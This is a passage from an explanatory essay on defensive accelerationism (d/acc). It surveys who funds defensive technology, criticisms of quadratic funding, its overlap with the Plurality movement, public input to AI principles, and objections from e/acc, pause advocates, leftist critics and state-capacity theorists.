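An advance purchase commitment also pays only for results, but it rewards production as well as invention. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion toward vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries. Manufacturers agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose, and the donors paid a subsidy that roughly doubled what manufacturers received for early doses, to help cover the cost of factories. By 2020, according to the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, the vaccines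 had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Companies had developed much of the technology before the donors made their promise, so the program is stronger evidence that a guaranteed market can increase supply than that it can lead companies to invent a new vaccine.

A similar promise could work for the powered respirator that Esvelt wants for essential workers. The buyer would have to specify comfort, price and protection, and companies would compete to meet the specification. To fit d/acc, the contract could also require the winner to publish its design.

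### The money since 2023

The table separates money that funders have awarded from money they have only promised. Some promises are for credit instead of cash.

| Funder | Paid, awarded or due for payment | Promised, offered or set aside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balvi | $15 million to UC San Diego; $9.4 million to the University of Maryland | $200 million for Covid and pandemic projects, presumably including these gifts |
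| Buterin | $250,000 for deep funding | 16,384 ether, worth about $45 million in January 2026 |
| Gitcoin | $695,000 in spring 2025, including donations | $1.8 million in late 2025, part of it since paid |
| Entrepreneur First | Not published | $250,000 for each company it backs |
| Open Philanthropy | $165,000 for a far-ultraviolet event | |
| Anthropic | | $100 million in credit and $4 million in cash for software security |
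| OpenAI | | $1 billion in credit for critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI Foundation | | $25 billion for health and AI resilience |
| DARPA | $29.5 million for its AI contest | |
| British government | | £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab; £59 million for mathematically guaranteed AI safety |

Some of Balvi's money came from an unsolicited gift of cryptocurrency. In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent Buterin a huge quantity of it, and he gave much of it to CryptoRelief, an Indian Covid charity. In 2022 the charity returned $100 million for him to spend on riskier scientific projects through Balvi. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin pledges millions for COVID-19, future pandemic research* reported that he and CryptoRelief's founder decided in June 2023 to put in another $100 million. The Defiant's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics* lists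 ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light among the priorities.

The gift to UC San Diego created an institute that studies how long germs survive in the air and how far they travel. Its first samplers are at a beach near the Mexican border, where sewage flows into the ocean and sea spray carries bacteria inland. The institute must publish the work in open-access journals and put its rights to any new equipment in the public domain. The gift to Maryland supports research on disinfecting air, according to TechStory, a less reliable source than a university's own announcement.

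Buterin's 2026 fund covers open and verifiable technology more broadly, from secure chips and operating systems to biotechnology. He plans to spend it over several years, so recipients have received at most $45 million so far, and the fund's dollar value changes with the price of ether.

Gitcoin's spring 2025 round gave several defensive projects the maximum of about $20,000 each. They included OpenZeppelin Contracts, a library of reusable code for Ethereum programs, and BrightID, a proof-of-personhood system. The next round was nominally larger, at $1.8 million. Gitcoin describes that money as distributed in October and November 2025, but its summary of the results more accurately calls it "available", since contestants were still working out how to divide the $350,000 for deep funding six months later.

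Entrepreneur First backs companies that expect to make a profit. *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) offered founders a stipend for 12 weeks while they looked for a partner and an idea. The firm could then invest $125,000 for 8 percent of the company, plus another $125,000 that would convert into shares later. Microsoft added up to $350,000 in cloud credit. Clifford, who co-founded the firm and helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, calls better defensive technology "close to a free lunch". This is too generous, because money and engineers always have other uses. His model works well for a security product that hospitals will buy, but poorly for a vaccine recipe that is given away.

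### From Zuzalu to the d/acc day

Much of this money moves through personal networks. Zuzalu, which Buterin started, brought about 200 people to live together in Montenegro for two months in the spring of 2023. They worked on cryptography, longevity, AI and other subjects. Several groups have since organized similar gatherings, including Edge City, which met in Chiang Mai, Thailand, in 2024 and later in California and Patagonia. In Chiang Mai, participants used Cursive, an app based on homomorphic encryption, to find interests they shared with someone without revealing their other interests. This was a small field test of a privacy tool, though the users were unusually patient and technical.

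In November 2024, the d/acc day at Devcon in Bangkok brought together people who work on biological defense, computer security, brain technology and physical resilience. Buterin gave a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision* (2024), and joined the *d/acc closing panel* (2024) with the economists Eli Dourado and Robin Hanson, an early advocate of prediction markets. Buterin was delighted that specialists seemed interested in one another's fields, though he is not a neutral judge of his own event. For people with unfashionable projects, meeting a funder from another field can matter as much as the talks.

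Clifford had a different circle of advisers, including Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google; Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark; and Kate Bingham, who had led Britain's Covid vaccine purchases. They could introduce founders to governments and large companies, which are likely customers for many defensive products.

### How small is it, and what goes short?

The payments in the table total about $55 million. In January 2025, Microsoft said it would spend around $80 billion on AI data centers in one fiscal year, or about $55 million every six hours. Even if Balvi and Buterin had already spent everything they have set aside, the total would be less than two days of that spending.

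This comparison exaggerates the gap, because most spending on defensive technology has nothing to do with d/acc. For example, the US government requested $13 billion for civilian cybersecurity in its 2025 budget, mostly to protect its own agencies. Data centers can also serve defense by running AI that repairs software or designs vaccines. But governments can withdraw funding quickly. In 2025, the US government canceled mRNA vaccine projects worth more than twice Balvi's entire allocation.

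In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation announced $25 billion for health and AI resilience, which could change how defensive technology is funded. The foundation did not set a deadline or divide the money between the two areas at the time. Most of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so its ability to pay for defenses against AI risks depends on OpenAI's commercial success.

Physical resilience is the most underfunded area. None of the sums in the table is mainly for local power, stored food or spare parts, though Buterin made supply chains a priority in his first essay. Replacing old equipment is also neglected, since credit for AI products doesn't pay for it. In biology, private donors have favored research on clean air over stockpiles of respirators, which cost far more. Gitcoin mostly funds Ethereum's own needs. Its *GG24 Domains and Allocations* set targets of $600,000 for developer tools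 and $150,000 for privacy, and none of its six areas covered pandemics.

### Popularity and dependence on one donor

Buterin agrees with critics that quadratic funding turns into a popularity contest. He says projects must put a lot of effort into campaigning, and that apps people use every day win money while the obscure code underneath them gets none. The spring 2025 results support only part of this. OpenZeppelin's library, the sort of background code he worried about, received the maximum. One developer-tools project came fifth in number of donors but 22nd in matching money, so having many donors did not guarantee a large match. Campaigning still mattered. One team blamed its weak marketing on travel, and Gitcoin advised projects to ask their supporters to donate to others in the round too.

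A better criticism is that participants can't tell why they won or lost. The team that came 22nd asked Gitcoin to publish how many of the team's donors the filters had removed and how similar the rest were. Insiders may also have an advantage because donors know their names. Human Passport, which supplied the model that screened donors, was familiar to everyone who gave and was among the projects that received the maximum, though that isn't evidence of cheating.

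The number of donors is also shrinking. Gitcoin counted 47,513 donors in its eighteenth round, in August 2023, and 9,991 in spring 2025. The two quadratic rounds Giveth ran that autumn had about 1,286. These figures exaggerate the fall because the 2023 event combined 11 separate rounds, but the average raised per round also fell, from about $62,000 to $18,000.

The charge that d/acc depends on one donor is mostly right for money given explicitly in its spirit. Buterin controls or has set aside about $245 million, roughly a hundred times what the two 2025 Gitcoin events offered. He could lose interest or misjudge a whole field, or the price of ether could collapse. If DARPA, the British government and the AI companies count as funders of d/acc, the money no longer depends on him, but it does depend on institutions whose power d/acc is meant to limit.

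Quadratic funding doesn't solve this problem, because it gives many people a say in how money is divided while most of the money still comes from a few sources. In spring 2025, almost 10,000 donors influenced how Gitcoin divided $600,000, but they contributed only 14 percent of the combined total. Having several sponsors would help. In the following round, outside partners promised $632,500, just over a third of the money available.

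## Which political movements share the program, and which reject it?

Buterin can pay for research himself, but he needs political allies to get rules on DNA orders, AI liability and computing power. The closest is Plurality, a program for using technology to help people cooperate across their differences. Its best-known advocates are the economist Glen Weyl, one of Buterin's co-authors on quadratic funding, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister until 2024.

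### Plurality

Weyl (2022), in *Why I Am a Pluralist*, described the direction he wanted technology to take. Two years later he, Tang and many contributors published a book called *Plurality*. Buterin (2024), in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, explains that the book divides this century's ideologies into three. Technocrats would let AI and a small elite run the economy and give everyone a share. Libertarians would protect property and contracts, and rely on people's freedom to leave any system that mistreats them. Supporters of plurality would use the internet to learn much more about what voters want and make better public decisions. Weyl thinks technocracy risks authoritarian rule, libertarianism risks conflict, and old-style democracy risks falling behind both.

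D/acc and Plurality have much the same opponents, and supporters of both recommend Community Notes, Polis and quadratic funding. *Technological Metamodernism*, a book published online as a dialogue, says democracy is the most significant unfinished part of d/acc and proposes using Plurality to complete it. Plurality's *What People Are Saying* includes an endorsement from Buterin, though he had also contributed to the Plurality book.

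Supporters of d/acc start with the problem of how people can protect themselves from an attacker, while Weyl and Tang start with how people who disagree can act together. Weyl and Tang expect public institutions to carry out much of what those people agree on.

Online fraud shows the difference between tools that people can use without anyone's permission and rules that only a state can impose on platforms. Buterin's examples include digital wallets that warn their owners of scams. In March 2024 Tang's ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people, and about 450 of those who volunteered discussed fraudulent advertising in online groups. That July Taiwan's legislature passed a law that requires large platforms to verify their advertisers and makes them liable if they ignore reports of scams.

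Tang describes the approach to government with two programming terms, "fork" and "merge". Volunteers in the g0v movement built alternative versions of government websites, which people could reach by changing an "o" in the address to a zero. Ministries adopted the most popular ones. When masks ran short in February 2020, volunteers built maps of the pharmacies that still had some. The maps were a decentralized defense, but they worked because the government rationed masks and published each pharmacy's stock.

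### Votes from people who think alike

Plurality proposes giving less weight to votes from people who think alike. If 10,000 people vote independently and at random, their votes mostly cancel out, and the typical margin is about 100, the square root of 10,000. A bloc of 10,000 people who vote the same way always moves the margin by 10,000. Weyl and Tang would therefore count a bloc of N votes as √N votes.

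Somebody has to decide who thinks alike, and people will pretend to be independent if they benefit from it. Buterin suggests inferring who thinks alike from the votes themselves. Each pair of voters gets one vote, which the system divides among the issues they agree on. In a simplified version of his example, Alice, Bob and Charlie vote the same way on all four issues on a ballot, and they vote yes on the last one. David and Eve agree only on the last issue, where both vote no. The first three voters form three pairs, each of which gives a quarter of a vote to yes, for a total of 0.75. David and Eve's pair gives a whole vote to no, so no wins even though three of the five people voted yes.

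This rule gives the least weight to accounts that one person controls, since they agree on everything. It isn't a complete defense because, as Buterin admits, an attacker's takings in the funding version still grow with the square of the number of accounts. The rule also reduces the influence of people who agree for good reason, such as neighbors who share a polluted well.

Buterin has reservations about Weyl and Tang's book. Its goals include raising economic output by 10 percent and extending life by two decades, which he considers good but far short of what he wants from technology. He also notes that it discusses combining perspectives without saying that some are better than others. He would add prediction markets because they reward people for being right.

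### Public input to AI

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit founded by Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, applies similar methods to AI. In 2023 it worked with Anthropic to ask roughly 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis to submit 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a list of principles, then trained one model on that list and another on Anthropic's own principles. The two lists shared about half their ideas. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's list showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories.

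The experiment is good evidence that a company can train a model on rules it didn't write without making the model less capable. But it gave the public no power to restrain Anthropic, which ran the training, decided what to do with the result, and didn't have to follow the public's input. The company later adopted one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models.

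### Is choosing technologies a form of central planning?

In his manifesto, Andreessen borrows an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought central planning fails because knowledge is scattered among millions of people and no planner can collect it. By the same reasoning, nobody can know in advance which technologies should be developed faster. Andreessen still seems to have approved of Buterin's essay. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thought it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and a social-media account warning of human extinction had ever shared approvingly.

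Guillaume Verdon, who promotes e/acc under the name Beff Jezos and runs the hardware company Extropic, was less accommodating. He debated Buterin on a podcast from Andreessen's investment firm, and a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* lists whether anyone can steer acceleration as a topic. According to a secondhand account in BitcoinEthereumNews' *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?*, Verdon argued that broad, competitive progress spreads power better than regulation does, and that slowing down to build safeguards could let less scrupulous developers get ahead.

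Most of d/acc isn't central planning in Hayek's sense. A donor who pays for air filters doesn't stop anyone from building something else, and if she has misjudged the filters, she loses only her own money. Hayek's argument is stronger against the soft pause, in which three bodies would stop everyone's machines. His argument is also a good reason to want many funders of defensive technology instead of one.

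Verdon's claim about competition depends on how AI companies grow. If two companies grow by the same percentage each year, a 10 percent lead stays at 10 percent. Buterin worries about growth that speeds up as a company gets bigger. Suppose a company's growth rate is proportional to its size, and a company of size 1 starts out growing at 100 percent a year. After 0.9 years it reaches size 10, while a rival that started at 1.1 reaches 110. The rival was 10 percent larger and is now eleven times as large. Nobody knows whether AI companies will grow like this, but if they do, accelerating everything will concentrate power.

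The cost of hardware is a problem for both sides. BitcoinEthereumNews points out that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, which only a few organizations can afford. This limits the competition Verdon relies on. It also limits what Buterin's cryptographic tools can do, since better voting systems don't give more people access to chips.

### A comfortable reason to keep building

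Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for an international halt to work on superintelligence, because they expect that any such AI built with current methods would kill everyone. If they are right, defensive technologies such as air filters would not protect anyone from it, and d/acc's praise for builders who do protective work may give them a comfortable reason to continue. Soares knows the program, and Buterin thanked him for feedback on the first d/acc essay.

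Buterin is closer to pause advocates on timing than the name "defensive accelerationism" suggests. Coinlive reports that in the debate with Verdon, he said artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking, would be safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four. He thought a four-year delay would be worthwhile and a 400-year delay unacceptable, but he questioned whether humanity could choose the slower path.

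The charge that d/acc offers comfort concerns its supporters, whom it could influence in either direction. It might lead a programmer to leave an AI company and verify code, which would stop them adding to the danger, or to keep adding to it by training ever more capable models under the label of defense. Nobody has counted which is more common. The claim that defenses would fail against a superintelligence is an objection to the program itself, and pause advocates currently have the stronger case because most of the defenses Buterin would rely on aren't in place.

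### Who owns the machines?

Evgeny Morozov's 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here* popularized the term "solutionism" for treating political conflicts as problems that technology can fix. Weyl has made a related complaint about technocrats. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, Scott Alexander replied that he wasn't defending technocracy but did like evidence-based policy. Buterin could make a similar argument for air filters, which remove germs even when political conflicts remain unresolved.

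Ownership is harder for d/acc to deal with. In *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme*, Durand Folco (2026) describes an alliance between Silicon Valley's elites and the Trump administration, and places Andreessen in an antidemocratic branch of accelerationism. In *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, Toscano (2026) asks whether a new form of capitalist power is taking shape around the largest technology companies, and what this means for movements that want to halt and dismantle their infrastructure, including data centers. Durand Folco's main targets are much further from democracy than Buterin is, but the concern about ownership applies to d/acc too, because someone who installs free privacy software may still have to rent computing power from one of a few companies.

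Durand Folco also attacks the "network state", an online community that acquires territory, as an enclave for the rich where citizens become customers. Buterin has suggested trying Plurality's methods in network states. The worry is fair for some of the movements associated with d/acc, but a vaccine recipe would be just as useful to people outside the enclave.

Plurality offers more ideas about ownership than d/acc does. In an earlier book, Weyl proposed that owners declare a price for their property, pay a yearly tax on it, and sell to anyone who offers that price. At a 7 percent tax, a company that valued its data center at $1 billion would owe $70 million a year. Declaring a lower price would reduce the tax but make the data center easier for someone else to buy. *Plurality* extends the idea to assets that several groups partly own, and Buterin thinks such rules could keep whoever builds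 something very powerful from owning all of it.

These rules would have their own problems, because the richest company could outbid everyone for other companies' data centers and a government would have to impose the tax. D/acc's funders have so far paid for research, software and equipment, none of which changes who owns the data centers. The left's objection therefore challenges d/acc's core claim, which is that it is meant to keep power from concentrating.

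### What only a state can do

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty needs a state strong enough to enforce laws and a society strong enough to control the state. Without a state, they think, people tend to live in fear of violence or under customs that tightly restrict them. Buterin draws nearly the opposite lesson from Zomia.

The history of waterworks, Covid vaccines and DNA screening supports them on taxes and enforcement. Buterin concedes a similar point about his own field. U.Today's *Ethereum's Buterin* (2026) reports that he called Ethereum the "wrong-shaped tool" for completely fixing the world, because enforcing change everywhere takes more central power than Ethereum's community accepts.

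The best reply for d/acc is that a government can have the power to tax without the power to surveil. For example, it can buy filters for every school without learning anything about the pupils. The objection therefore defeats any version of d/acc that would do without the state, but good defenses could still reduce the need for surveillance.

### Cryptocurrency money

When the first essay appeared, a columnist at Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, made a friendly version of this criticism, saying d/acc was easy to see as a rebranding of the Ethereum community's left-wing libertarianism. That may well be true, but it doesn't make d/acc wrong, since air filters, memory-safe code and Community Notes would work just as well without blockchains.

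The criticism is stronger against the tools that do depend on blockchains. Where members vote with tokens, an AI company could buy influence over a system meant to restrain it. U.Today also quotes Buterin as regretting that Ethereum has played "a very limited role" in improving people's lives. He thought Starlink, the encrypted messenger Signal and AI models that run on a user's own device had done more. None of these is a blockchain, and Starlink is an odd example for a decentralization program because one company controls the satellite network.

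### Whose defense?

Governments often call their armies defensive, and anyone can do the same with a favorite technology. *Technological Metamodernism* compares d/acc to a Rorschach test, in which people see whatever is on their minds. Buterin is somewhat protected against this bias because he distrusts his own side's weapons. Unchained quotes his remark that enthusiasm for military technology requires believing the dominant power "will reliably be one of the good guys".

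People who care about freedom can disagree even about a tool with no military use. In May 2024 Google announced an Android feature that would analyze phone calls and warn users about likely scams, without sending the conversation off the phone. Buterin thought it was the kind of technology he had been advocating, but Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, saw it as a step toward something more oppressive.

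Weyl prefers a Taiwanese app called Message Checker, which has separate filters for suspicious links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. If the company added a filter that flagged some political topic as dangerous, users could leave it off and keep the protection against scams.

That answer works when a tool protects the person who runs it, but not when the tool protects everyone else from that person, because someone ordering dangerous DNA would switch off the screening. In such cases somebody has to decide for everyone what counts as an attack, so this objection also applies to the core claim. The d/acc research group runs a small online project to question the program's categories, though it assumes that questioning will make them stronger.

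### After e/acc

By 2026 e/acc was much less visible than two years earlier. One likely reason is that its supporters had gotten much of what they wanted. Durand Folco lists the deregulation of the digital industry, the choice of the investor David Sacks as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. Because policy moved in e/acc's direction, its decline wasn't a victory for d/acc.

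D/acc is better known than it was in 2023, mostly among people who already followed Buterin. His debate with Verdon first aired on a cryptocurrency podcast, and a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* brought the debate to the investment firm's wider audience in April 2026. The cryptocurrency wallet maker imToken drew attention to a full day on d/acc at Devconnect, an Ethereum conference in Argentina. The Reader in the dialogue of *Technological Metamodernism* describes the movement as "mostly crypto people and a few researchers".

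In his review of *Plurality*, Buterin wrote that large groups unite around principles, a task or a leader, and that principles last longest. D/acc has principles, but its main essays and most of the money given in its name still come from him. Governments and companies now pursue parts of the program, including DNA screening and automated software repair, but usually for their own reasons and without using the d/acc name. Their work may help defense, but it is weak evidence that the movement has political influence.
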